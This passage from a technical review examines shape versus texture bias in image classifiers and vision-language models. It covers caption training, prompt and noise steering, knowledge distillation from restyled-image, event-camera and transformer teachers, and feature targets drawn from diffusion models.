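Learning from captions doesn't guarantee a shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues measured a shape bias of 20.8% for a CLIP model whose image network is a ResNet-50, slightly less than for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. A CLIP model with a ResNet-101 scored 25.4%. The 60% usually cited for CLIP is for versions with a vision transformer, while a transformer trained on ImageNet labels alone scored 45.4%. Combining a transformer with caption training thus seems to produce a stronger shape bias than either does alone, although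 the training sets also differ.

Fine-tuning a CLIP transformer on ImageNet lowered its shape bias from 59.8% to 32.1%. This fits the view that ImageNet's labels and standard training encourage networks to use texture. ViT-22B, however, kept a high shape bias after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and nobody has shown why the two networks responded differently.

More recent evidence suggests that language can also increase shape bias in smaller experiments. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used language to guide networks that learned from labelled images. The guided networks shifted markedly from texture to shape on a cue-conflict set made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The images in this set differ from the standard cue-conflict images, so the size of the shift isn't comparable with the scores above.

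### Vision-language models

Models such as GPT-4V and LLaVA answer questions about images in ordinary language. Most of them pass features from an image network, often a CLIP transformer, to a large language model. Gavrikov and colleagues showed such models the standard cue-conflict images. In one test, they asked the models to choose the best of the 16 categories. In another, they asked for a short caption, which a separate program assigned to the closest category.

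The table gives some of their results. The last column is the share of images for which the multiple-choice answer matched either the shape or the texture.

| Model | Shape bias, multiple choice | Shape bias, captions | Answers matching either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 73.2% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 63.2% | 82.3% |
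| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 64.0% | 82.6% |
| Emu2-Chat | 52.9% | 59.6% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |

Across the 19 models that could do both tasks, shape bias averaged 61.6% for multiple choice and 63.9% for captions. GPT-4V was the only one to favour texture in multiple choice. It also declined to answer about a tenth of the questions, far more than any other model. The size of the language model had no consistent effect on shape bias. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores may not hold for multimodal models from 2025 and 2026.

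Gavrikov and colleagues argue that the language model changes how the whole system uses visual cues. To test this, they compared 11 vision-language models with those models' image networks, run as separate classifiers. Adding the language model changed many individual answers but had no consistent effect on shape bias, which rose in five cases and fell in six. The changes ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 points and averaged almost exactly zero. The image network therefore seems to account for most of the preference for shape.

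The language models turned mixed evidence into confident answers. In the three models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, nearly all the probability usually went to a single option. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers in only 17.7% of cases. The researchers infer that the language model ignores one of the cues, but it doesn't discard that cue entirely, since a different question can make the model use it.

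### Steering with words and with pixels

Asking for the "primary shape" in an image had little effect on most models, while asking for the "primary texture" shifted them more, towards texture. Gavrikov and colleagues also had a language model write new prompts repeatedly, telling it the resulting score each time. The best prompts moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 as low as 49% and as high as 72%, and the model's answers matched either the shape or the texture about as often as before. This range is a best case, because the search used the same images as the final test.

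Instructions affect people to a similar extent. In Geirhos and colleagues' original experiment, telling participants to ignore shape lowered their shape bias from 96% to about 70%.

Prompts had a smaller effect on whether the models relied on coarse or fine detail. Gavrikov and colleagues combined the low frequencies (coarse detail) of one photograph with the high frequencies (fine detail) of another and counted which photograph the model named. With a neutral prompt, LLaVA-NeXT 7B named the low-frequency photograph in 52.4% of the decisions that matched either photograph, and InternVL-Chat 1.1 did so in 34.5%. The best prompts changed these figures by at most about four percentage points. InternVL has the higher shape bias of the two but relies less on low frequencies, which is further evidence against treating coarse detail and shape as the same thing, although two models are too few to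 show much about how they relate in general.

Changing the image had much larger effects than changing the question. Cutting the cue-conflict images into 28 × 28 patches and shuffling them lowered shape bias from 59% to 8.4% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 68% to 6.1% for InternVL. Adding heavy Gaussian noise raised it to 89.5% for LLaVA-NeXT and 91.7% for InternVL. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.71 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.55 for InternVL, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

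Both alterations reduced the total number of answers that matched either shape or texture. But moderate noise also increased the number of shape answers, so the higher score didn't come only from lost texture answers. With the texture hidden, the models evidently recognised some shapes they had overlooked before. Stronger noise began to destroy the shape as well.

Adding this noise only at test time raised LLaVA-NeXT's score by 30 points, more than the 21 points that test noise added to Jaini and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50. A diffusion classifier also works from noisy copies of every test image, so part of the shape bias of Imagen and Stable Diffusion could come from the test noise rather than from training. Giving low noise levels more weight should limit this effect, but Jaini and colleagues did not report how shape bias changes with the noise level used for classification.

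## Teaching a student with a shape-biased teacher's predictions

Restyling, noise and blur all change the training images. Distillation can leave the images unchanged and instead train a student network to reproduce the predictions of a teacher that already has a shape bias. If learning those predictions also transfers the bias, a network could acquire it from ordinary photographs.

It isn't obvious that a student can learn shape bias from a teacher's predictions, because a shape-biased teacher and a texture-biased teacher both label an ordinary photograph of a cat "cat". The student can learn about the teacher's preference only from the exact probabilities.

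### Learning from class probabilities

A classifier first computes a score for each class, known as a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all classes j)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose there are only three classes, and a teacher gives a photograph a logit of 10 for "husky", 7 for "malamute" and 2 for "tabby cat". At T = 1 the probabilities are 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%, so the student's error hardly depends on what it predicts for the cat. At T = 4 they are 62%, 29% and 8%, so the student has to get all three roughly right to keep its error low.

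Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the temperature for this purpose. The usual loss combines the teacher's probabilities with the true label:

loss = (1 − α) × (error on the true label) + α × T² × (mismatch with the teacher)

The first error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives the correct label at T = 1. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two networks' probabilities at the higher temperature:

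mismatch = sum over all classes of p(teacher) × log [p(teacher) / p(student)]

The student learns only from labels at α = 0 and only from the teacher at α = 1. Raising the temperature T weakens the teacher's influence on the student's weights by a factor of about T², so multiplying the teacher term by T² keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant.

An early experiment suggested that a student can learn from images that only its teacher was trained on. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on handwritten digits, each shifted at random by up to two pixels, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained on unshifted digits made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, still using only unshifted digits, it made 74. The large network had other advantages, so its training on shifted digits may explain only part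 of the gain.

### What the probabilities reveal

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains the transfer with a linear classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of m features plus a constant. A label specifies only which side of the decision boundary an image is on, and many sets of weights satisfy that. The teacher's output also gives the image's distance from the boundary, so each output provides one equation for the weights and the constant. The student can therefore use m + 1 sufficiently different images to solve for the weights and the constant and recover the teacher's boundary exactly.

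Suppose two teachers recognise sheep, one with the score 0.8 × shape + 0.2 × texture and the other with 0.2 × shape + 0.8 × texture, and both answer "sheep" above 0.5. A typical sheep, with shape and texture both at 1, scores 1 with each teacher. A freshly shorn sheep, with shape at 1 and texture at 0.4, scores 0.88 with the first teacher and 0.52 with the second. Both teachers label it correctly, but a student that matches the first teacher's scores learns that missing wool matters little.

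In this example, the transfer would fail if shape and texture were equally strong in every photograph. The student could then match either teacher with any weights that add up to 1, so nothing would favour shape. Distillation on ordinary photographs therefore depends on the many pictures in which one cue is somewhat weaker than the other.

Real networks aren't linear, so Ojha and colleagues also tested the idea on digits. Their teacher learned from grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, while the students saw only the grey ones. Matching the teacher's probabilities raised a student's accuracy on coloured digits from 72.9% to 91.8%. It also raised the average overlap between the student's and teacher's decision boundaries for these digits from 0.42 to 0.67.

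In a similar test of colour, a ResNet-18 trained without colour distortion gave an ImageNet photograph and a recoloured copy the same label in 71.3% of cases. This rose to 82.1% with a teacher trained on colour distortion, but only to 74.0% with an ordinary teacher. Most of the 10.8-point gain therefore came from what the first teacher had learned, rather than from distillation in general.

### A teacher trained on restyled images

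In Ojha and colleagues' experiment on shape bias, the teacher was the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained only on restyled photographs. It has a shape bias of 81%. The student was a ResNet-18, which has a shape bias of 21% and a clean accuracy of 70.0% when trained on labels alone. All the students trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

They compared three ways to train the student: matching the teacher's class probabilities, matching its features in a middle layer, and matching its features near the output. The third method, contrastive distillation, pulls the two networks' features for the same image together and pushes those for different images apart. They tried each method with a low and a high weight on matching the teacher.

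| What the student matched | Shape bias, low weight | Shape bias, high weight | Clean accuracy, low weight | Clean accuracy, high weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 26% | 50% | 70.7% | 61.5% |
| Middle-layer features | 22% | 24% | 70.5% | 68.8% |
| Features near the output, contrastively | 24% | 25% | 70.0% | 69.6% |

A student can acquire a shape bias from its teacher without seeing a restyled image. With a high weight on the teacher's probabilities, the student closed nearly half of the 60-point gap to its teacher. The figures are averages over two training runs, which differed very little.

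But the student also became about as inaccurate as its teacher, which scores 60.2% on clean photographs. With the low weight it kept its accuracy and even improved slightly, but gained only five points of shape bias. Ojha and colleagues report no weights in between, so it is unclear whether a student could get most of the shape bias at a modest cost. (Their appendix gives the label a weight of 0.9 and the teacher 0.1 in the "higher" setting, and the reverse in the "lower" one. The two entries are probably swapped, since the student in the "higher" setting is the one that resembles the teacher.)

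Anyone who has the restyled images may do better to train on them directly. The ResNet-50 trained on restyled and ordinary photographs together had a shape bias of 37% and lost only 1.5 points of clean accuracy. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size.

Work on other kinds of bias also suggests that transfer is unreliable. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods for training teachers to ignore misleading cues, using five network sizes and four datasets. Standard distillation did not consistently pass on the benefit, and many students relied on the misleading cues more than their teachers did. Distillation worked best when teacher and student were similar in size. Augmenting the data, repeating the distillation, and starting the student from the teacher's weights each helped.

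### A transformer as the teacher

Ojha and colleagues also used a vision transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet as a teacher, with a shape bias of 61.5%. Its ResNet-18 students scored 20% after matching its probabilities, 22% after matching its intermediate features and 21% with the contrastive method, so almost none of the teacher's shape bias transferred. They argue that convolutional networks and transformers process images too differently for current distillation methods to overcome the difference.

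Their other experiments fit this explanation. Images designed to fool a ResNet-50 teacher fooled its ResNet-18 student 52.0% of the time, compared with 44.2% for a ResNet-18 trained alone. With the transformer as teacher, the two rates were nearly the same (21.6% and 21.9%). Distilling from another transformer also left the student's internal features about as different from the teacher's as before.

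The low weight on the transformer teacher could explain much of the result, though. The researchers gave its probabilities a weight of 0.2, against 1 for the labels. At its low weight, the restyled-image teacher passed on only about 8% of the gap in shape bias. The same share of the gap between 21% and 61.5% would be about three points, which is hard to distinguish from no effect with only two runs. A transformer teacher with a high weight would have been a fairer test.

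A student can learn a teacher's biases even when their architectures differ. *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (2020) trained a fully connected network on a convolutional network's outputs for handwritten digits. During training, the student developed more like its teacher than like a fully connected network trained alone, and it did better on corrupted digits. Distillation improved results on unfamiliar data when the teacher's biases suited the task, but not necessarily otherwise. Digits are much simpler than ImageNet photographs, so this doesn't show whether a transformer could pass its shape bias to a ResNet.

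### A teacher that sees changes in brightness

A teacher and its student can also receive different kinds of input. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2022) proposed this in *InBiaseD* to make networks more aware of shape. In NeurAI-Lab's code for *InBiaseD*, one ResNet-18 receives colour images and a second network receives images that show shape. Only the first network classifies new images.

In *The Shape of Events*, a preprint from September 2026, Soshun Kihara, Shunsuke Yasuki and Masato Taki used a teacher trained on recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness. Edges moving across the sensor produce a strong signal, and even surfaces produce none. Moving texture also registers, but less reliably than outlines, and colour doesn't register at all.

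The recordings come from N-ImageNet, which was made by displaying every ImageNet photograph on a monitor and filming it with an event camera, so each recording is paired with a photograph. During distillation, the teacher receives the recording, the student receives the photograph, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Both models are ResNet-34s.

Here the student has to predict how another network would classify a recording that the student isn't given, whereas in the restyled-image experiment teacher and student received the same photograph. A photograph's colours have no direct effect on the recording, so they are of limited use for this prediction, while its edges are very useful. The event teacher's shape bias is unknown, because there are no cue-conflict recordings to test it on. The distillation was partly meant to find out what such a teacher had learned.

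Kihara and colleagues trained two students using the loss above with T = 3. The first, with α = 0.2, learned from both the labels and the teacher. The second, with α = 1, learned from the teacher alone.

| ResNet-34 | α | Shape bias | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 21.2% | 73.9% |
| Event teacher and labels | 0.2 | 37.5% | 69.7% |
| Event teacher only | 1 | 48.7% | 53.5% |

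As with the restyled-image teacher, giving this teacher's predictions more weight raised the student's shape bias and lowered its accuracy. The loss of accuracy is understandable, since the teacher classifies only 48.4% of its own recordings correctly.

The student that learned from both sources also became better at recognising pictures with little or no texture, although it was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy rose from 41.4% to 49.0% on photographs reduced to pure black and white, from 10.8% to 13.3% on edge maps and from 3.3% to 5.4% on silhouettes. These gains mean that its higher shape bias isn't just a result of ignoring texture.

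### Whether the recordings made the difference

Distillation itself didn't raise shape bias. Kihara and colleagues trained a third student with an ordinary ResNet-34 as its teacher, again with α = 0.2, and its shape bias was 21.4%. Students of a teacher trained on greyscale photographs and of one trained on black-and-white photographs reached 25.1% and 28.4%. Removing colour from the teacher's input can therefore explain only a small part of the increase to 37.5%. (These three students trained with a lower learning rate than the event students, which may have had a slight effect.)

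The event teacher's low accuracy is another possible cause. A low-confidence teacher spreads its probabilities over many classes, which alone might change how a student learns. The best check is a teacher trained on edge maps, which classified 55.8% of its own images correctly. Its student followed the same training recipe as the event student but had a shape bias of only 27.0%. Ojha and colleagues, studying colour, likewise found that randomly softened labels, made without a teacher, had only a marginal effect.

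The 48.7% shape bias of the student that learned from the event teacher alone is harder to interpret. This student saw only the centre of each photograph, with no random alterations, while the ordinary network trained on random crops with further alterations. Training on centre crops raised the shape bias of Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 by nine points without a teacher. Kihara and colleagues did not train a student on an ordinary teacher's probabilities alone, so it isn't clear how much of the 48.7% comes from the recordings.

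The filters in the first layer of the teacher-only student were much smoother than the ordinary network's, with a correlation between neighbouring pixels of 0.575 instead of 0.391. The filters of the student that also used labels were hardly smoother (0.398), although its shape bias had risen by 16 points, so the shift towards shape evidently doesn't require smooth filters at the input. In the next group of layers, the two event students resembled each other slightly more than they resembled the other networks, but this is weak evidence because each network was trained only once.

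### Comparison with other kinds of training

Kihara and colleagues then compared the student trained on both the event teacher's predictions and the labels with five other ResNet-34s. Two of them also had a teacher, with α = 0.2. One teacher learned from edge maps, and the other from imitation recordings, which a program made by slightly shifting and recolouring two copies of a photograph and subtracting one from the other. The other three networks had no teacher. One trained on adversarial images, one on lightly noised images, and one on a mix of restyled and ordinary photographs.

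The column for altered colours gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs, averaged over ten hue rotations. The next-to-last column shows how many points of accuracy a network lost when the researchers added noise at the highest spatial frequencies, so lower is better there. For the last column, they trained linear probes on 19 image-classification tasks.

| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Altered colours | Sketches | Points lost to high-frequency noise | Average of 19 linear probes |
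|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 73.9% | 61.8% | 23.7% | 29.6 | 73.5% |
| Event teacher and labels | 37.5% | 69.7% | 65.4% | 28.1% | 12.2 | 75.1% |
| Edge-map teacher and labels | 27.0% | 71.1% | 66.1% | 27.9% | 35.5 | 73.7% |
| Imitation-event teacher and labels | not given | 71.8% | 58.4% | 20.5% | 10.7 | 68.1% |
| Adversarial images | 57.2% | 66.0% | 50.6% | 21.3% | 1.5 | 71.7% |
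| Light noise | 25.8% | 74.4% | 62.6% | 25.4% | 16.2 | 72.7% |
| Restyled and ordinary photographs | 42.8% | 72.2% | 62.3% | 30.8% | 10.3 | 72.6% |

Only the event student improved on ordinary training in all of the last four columns. Kihara and colleagues claim only that none of the alternatives reproduced this whole combination, not that any single improvement requires event recordings. The edge-map student, for instance, did as well as the event student on colours and sketches but lost more accuracy to high-frequency noise than the ordinary network did. Edge maps consist of thin, sharp lines, which may have taught it to rely on fine detail.

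Restyled photographs were the better choice for shape alone. The network trained on them had a higher shape bias than the event student and was more accurate on sketches. It scored 25.8% on edge maps, almost twice the event student's score. Its clean accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the event student. Kihara and colleagues object that the cue-conflict images resemble this network's training images, since style transfer produced both, but this objection doesn't apply to the sketches and edge maps.

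Training with noise raised shape bias only slightly here, but the noise was light. Its standard deviation was 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and only half of the images had it. In the diffusion recipe, about 99% of the images contain more noise than that. The comparison is therefore little evidence about the effect of heavy noise. Training with heavy noise raised the shape bias of Jaini and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 21% to 78% when they also added noise to the test images, and to 57% when they did not.

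The event student's advantage on high-frequency noise did not extend to ordinary pixel noise. It was more robust than the ordinary network to fog and JPEG compression, but less robust to heavy pixelation, which breaks up edges. The size of the advantage also depends on the test. When the researchers halved the strength of the noise and changed the shape of the frequency band, the losses shrank by a factor of roughly 100.

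Only the event student improved on every measure, but this distinction depends on small differences in the linear probes. Its average probe score was 1.6 points above the ordinary network's, while the light-noise and restyled-photograph networks scored 0.8 and 0.9 points below the ordinary network. Both improved on every other measure. Kihara and colleagues trained each ResNet-34 only once and reported the better of two probes for each task, so differences of about a point may not be reliable.

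Results also varied widely between tasks. The event student gained most on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and handwritten digits. The CIFAR photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to 224 pixels leaves them blurry, which should favour any network that relies less on fine detail. The adversarially trained network gained 14.6 points on CIFAR-100, despite losing 1.8 points on average. A gain on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to use outlines.

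### Stronger training and larger networks

Most of the event student's advantages shrank when Kihara and colleagues retrained it and the ordinary network for 300 passes instead of 120, with additional image alterations. On clean images, the ordinary network reached 75.9% accuracy and the student 70.8%. The student's lead fell from 4.4 to 2.0 points on sketches, from 3.6 to 1.8 on altered colours and from 17.4 to 4.2 on high-frequency noise. Its lead on the linear probes stayed about the same, at 1.3 points.

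The retrained student still showed one strong sign of relying on overall form. When the researchers cut photographs into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, its accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 53.8% for the retrained ordinary network. This 16.3-point gap is far larger than the five-point gap on intact photographs. The researchers did not report the shape bias of the retrained networks.

Distillation from event recordings also shifted VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Base, a larger and more recent convolutional network, towards shape on the cue-conflict images, although the paper plots these scores without giving exact values. When trained with both the teacher's predictions and the labels, ConvNeXt-Base lost 3.1 points of clean accuracy, ResNet-50 lost 10.7 and VGG-16 lost 13.1.

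The benefits were weaker in the largest networks. Kihara and colleagues tested five architectures against two kinds of weak adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The event student beat the ordinary network in 17 of 18 cases with ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but in only 2 of 12 with the two largest networks, ConvNeXt-Base and RepLKNet-31B.

All the recordings come from one dataset, filmed from a flat screen, so they lack the wide range of brightness that event cameras can handle and the way near and far objects shift against each other when a camera moves through a real scene. The students were all convolutional networks, so it is unknown whether a vision transformer, which often already has a stronger shape bias, would benefit from such a teacher. Kihara and colleagues used only the teacher's outputs and leave a comparison with matching its internal features to future work.

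## Using robust or shape-sensitive features as training targets

A student can also learn to match a teacher's internal features, which contain much more information than its class probabilities, such as where an object's parts are. This doesn't always transfer a shape bias, since the student models that Ojha and colleagues trained to match middle-layer features gained hardly any.

The usual loss for feature matching is

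loss = task error + λ × distance(P(student's features), teacher's features)

The task error is what the student would minimise anyway, such as its error on the labels, and λ sets the weight of the match. The projection P is a small network that converts the student's features into the teacher's format. Researchers train it along with the student and discard it afterwards. The distance is often the squared difference or the negative of the cosine similarity. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of two lists of numbers, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

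### What makes a target useful

The student has to be able to predict the target from its own input. Suppose the teacher sees a sharp photograph of a dog and the student sees a noisy copy in which the fur is invisible. Let t be the teacher's features, s(x) the student's prediction from the noisy copy x, and m(x) the average of t over all the photographs that could have produced x. For the squared distance,

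average of ‖t − s(x)‖² = average of ‖t − m(x)‖² + average of ‖m(x) − s(x)‖²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the student, so the student can only reduce the second, by making s(x) equal to m(x). Averaging over many possible dogs removes the details of the fur from m(x) but keeps the rough form of the body. The student therefore learns little about details that its input hides, even if the target contains them. (The student in *The Shape of Events* faced a similar problem with class probabilities, because its teacher saw event recordings.)

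A training target has to be predictable and carry information the task needs, and it should leave out misleading cues. A target that is the same for every image is perfectly predictable but useless, because it carries no information about the image.

Training a student to match features that lack misleading cues doesn't remove those cues from the student. The loss only requires that P can compute the teacher's features from the student's, so the student can also keep its features for fur and still use them to classify. This may be one reason why matching middle-layer features had so little effect on shape bias.

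### A separate output for shape

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, added a separate output for shape so that one network could use both shape and texture. A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of features called a token. An additional class token collects information from the patches, and the network uses it to classify the image. Naseer and colleagues added a second such token, the shape token, and trained it to imitate the ResNet-50 that had learned only from restyled photographs.

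The shape token adapts a design from *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), in which an extra token learns from an ordinary teacher. That paper found that convolutional networks made better teachers than transformers, probably because the student inherits some of their built-in preferences. The shape token matches the teacher's class probabilities rather than its internal features, but it gives the student a separate set of features for shape.

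The table compares transformers of two sizes. The last column measures how well each token locates objects, as explained below.

| Transformer and training | Token | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Overlap with the true object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, restyled photographs without a teacher | Class | 87% | 40.5% | 29.4 |
| Tiny, with the shape-biased teacher | Class | 35% | 71.8% | 40.0 |
| Tiny, with the shape-biased teacher | Shape | 44% | 63.4% | 42.2 |
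| Small, restyled photographs without a teacher | Class | 93% | 52.5% | 37.5 |
| Small, with the shape-biased teacher | Class | 39% | 75.3% | 42.0 |
| Small, with the shape-biased teacher | Shape | 47% | 67.7% | 42.4 |

The shape token has a shape bias eight or nine points higher than the class token's and is about eight points less accurate. It still classifies by texture slightly more often than by shape, and its shape bias is far below the teacher's 81%. Its shape bias may be no higher than an ordinary transformer's, since Gavrikov and colleagues measured 45.4% for one trained on ImageNet labels alone. But the two tokens contain different information. Their average cosine similarity was 0.35 in the tiny network and 0.68 in the small one, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for the class token and the extra token in the original design.

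Naseer and colleagues also tested whether the network had learned where objects are, although nobody had shown it any outlines. Marking the patches that a token draws on most gives a rough mask of the object. The score is the Jaccard index, which is the area that the mask and the true object share divided by the total area they cover, here multiplied by 100. Ordinary transformers scored 32.2 (tiny) and 29.2 (small), and the shape token raised these scores by 10 and 13 points.

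The shape bias probably does not explain this improvement. The same network's class token did almost as well, although it was biased toward texture, and the tiny transformer trained only on restyled photographs did worse than the ordinary version, despite a shape bias of 87%. The comparison also lacks a transformer with an ordinary convolutional teacher, so any such teacher might give the same benefit.

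Transformers trained only on restyled photographs did much worse on corrupted images than ordinary transformers did. The corruption error rose from 71.1 to 94.4 for the tiny network and from 54.6 to 84.0 for the small one. But the ordinary networks had trained with heavy augmentation and the others with none, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of shape bias. The table of corruption errors doesn't include the networks with a shape token.

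Researchers can also build training targets directly from shape. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses shape prototypes based on silhouettes in an early stage of training. The resulting network was the only one in the paper's comparison with a shape bias above 50%. The paper also reports higher average accuracy on the 17 OOD datasets, which include the cue-conflict images.

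### Diffusion features for robust classifiers

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) gave adversarially trained classifiers an additional target, the features a diffusion model computes in its middle layers while denoising an image. This made the classifiers more accurate, both on clean images and under attack.

They chose a diffusion model's features as training targets partly because of the features' frequency content. They trained a linear probe on these features for CIFAR-10, attacked it, and measured the spatial frequencies of the attack's pixel changes. The changes were mostly low-frequency, as they are for adversarially trained networks, whereas attacks on an ordinary classifier contained more high frequencies. The probe withstood weak attacks better than the ordinary classifier did, but it was no substitute for adversarial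 training.

At each training step, the attack alters a photograph and the classifier computes features from the altered version. The diffusion model, whose weights stay fixed, receives the original photograph with light noise, along with its label. The classifier then learns from

loss = adversarial training loss − λ × cosine similarity(P(classifier's features of the attacked image), diffusion features of the original)

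where λ is 1.2. The target contains no trace of the attack, so the classifier has to extract from the attacked image what the attack has left intact. Classification doesn't require the diffusion model, and training takes only 4% longer on the CIFAR datasets and 13% longer on ImageNet.

Each pair in the table shows accuracy first without and then with the diffusion target. The attack can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255 for the CIFAR datasets and by up to 4 for ImageNet. Some of the networks were also trained on millions of images generated by a diffusion model.

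| Dataset and network | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 84.6% → 89.2% | 55.3% → 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% → 93.2% | 67.3% → 67.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 68.3% → 69.9% | 35.7% → 36.3% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.9% → 74.5% | 49.4% → 51.8% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.4% → 76.3% | 54.3% → 56.4% |
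| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.7% → 76.9% | 54.9% → 55.5% |

The gains are modest but consistent, and on CIFAR-10 they were larger when training used no generated images. The diffusion target therefore seems to supply some of the same information as extra data, but also some that extra data doesn't, since the target still helps when there are millions of extra images.

The noise level of the diffusion model's input had little effect. With one million generated images, CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack was between 63.9% and 64.3% for noise levels from 0.05 to 0.5, compared with 63.4% without a target. Stable Diffusion, which was not trained specifically on CIFAR-10, raised accuracy only to 63.6%. Adversarially training the diffusion model's own encoder as a classifier worked less well than using its features as a target, reaching 87.8% accuracy on clean images and 55.8% under attack.

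Huang and colleagues also tried features from CLIP, DINOv3 (which learns from unlabelled images) and MAE (which learns to fill in hidden patches). With all three, training collapsed within a few passes, even when they reduced λ to 0.1. They suggest that these encoders never learned to compute stable features from noisy images, so the classifier can't predict those features from an attacked image. But a collapse at such a low weight could also have a technical cause, such as a few abnormally large feature values dominating the cosine similarity. Huang and colleagues had to correct two such values in the diffusion features for ImageNet before using them.

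None of these experiments measured shape bias, which neither robustness to attack nor reliance on low frequencies guarantees.

### A noise-trained classifier as the target

Jaini and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 might also provide useful target features because of its shape bias. Huang and colleagues ran a related test of whether a diffusion model's features are useful only because it learned from noisy images.

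They trained the encoder of their CIFAR-10 diffusion model from labels, on images with the same light noise they used to extract diffusion features. This noise-trained classifier was about as accurate as a linear probe on the diffusion features. They then used its features as the target for a WRN-28-10, with one million generated images and everything else unchanged. This slightly lowered accuracy under attack, to 62.62% from 63.35% with no target, while the diffusion target raised it to 64.09%.

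The two targets also changed how sensitive the student was to different frequencies. The diffusion target made the student less sensitive to pixel changes overall, with the largest drop at low frequencies, where its sensitivity was concentrated. The noise-trained classifier's features made the student more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, which is the opposite of what a target meant to discourage the use of fine texture should do.

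Huang and colleagues conclude that learning from noisy images isn't enough and that the generative objective is critical. Their experiment supports the first conclusion for light noise, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective, because the diffusion model had learned from many noise levels and the classifier from only one. The diffusion model also received each image's label as an input when it computed the target, which isn't possible for a classifier, so its features may have contained information about the label that the classifier's lacked.

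The result is even less informative about heavy noise, because the standard deviation of the noise was only 0.1, far lower than for most images in Jaini and colleagues' recipe. Huang and colleagues cite that recipe as evidence that noise training raises shape bias but lowers OOD accuracy, although OOD accuracy fell only when the test images were noisy too. They did not measure the shape bias of either their noise-trained classifier or its student. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no other test that used a noise-trained classifier's features as targets, so it is unknown whether a student can acquire a shape bias this way.

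### Targets for image generators

Feature matching can also work in the other direction, with an image encoder as the teacher and a diffusion model as the student. In representation alignment, the diffusion model learns to restore a noisy image while also learning to match its features for each patch, taken from one of its layers, to the encoder's features for the same patch of the clean image. This helps the model learn to generate good images much sooner.

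*What Matters for Representation Alignment* (Singh, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 encoders as training targets for image generators and found that an encoder's ImageNet accuracy was only weakly correlated with the quality of the generated images. Quality was measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), and its correlation with accuracy had an absolute value of 0.26. Researchers had assumed that the encoders whose features best predict ImageNet labels would work best.

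A much better predictor was spatial structure, which is high if neighbouring patches of an image have more similar features than distant ones. The simplest of their four measures is

spatial structure = average similarity of nearby patches − average similarity of distant patches

where similarity is cosine similarity and "distant" means at least half the height of the image apart. The correlations of the four measures with FID were between 0.85 and 0.89 in size. Spatial structure thus accounts for over 70% of the variation in FID, and ImageNet accuracy for about 7%.

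PE-Core-G, for example, is an encoder with 1.9 billion parameters whose patch features reach 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Using them as the target led to an FID of 32.3. PE-Spatial-B, a much smaller encoder derived from PE-Core-G and tuned for spatial tasks, reaches only 53.1% accuracy but led to an FID of 21.0. Even hand-designed features such as HOG, which records the directions of edges in small regions, improved somewhat on training without a target.

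Two further experiments suggest the relationship is causal. Singh and colleagues first added a summary of the whole image to each patch's features in the encoder DINOv2. ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4 because the patches had become more alike. They then did the reverse, subtracting part of the average over all patches from each patch's features and rescaling the result. They also replaced the usual projection, which treats each patch separately, with a small convolution that includes each patch's neighbours. With PE-Core-G as the encoder, the two changes together improved FID from 32.4 to 18.2.

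Much of this improvement is in how quickly the model trains. With DINOv2, the same changes improved FID from 19.1 to 17.0 at 100,000 training steps, but only from 7.8 to 7.5 at 400,000. With PE-Core-G, which was a weaker target before the changes, they still improved FID substantially at 400,000 steps, from 10.4 to 7.8.

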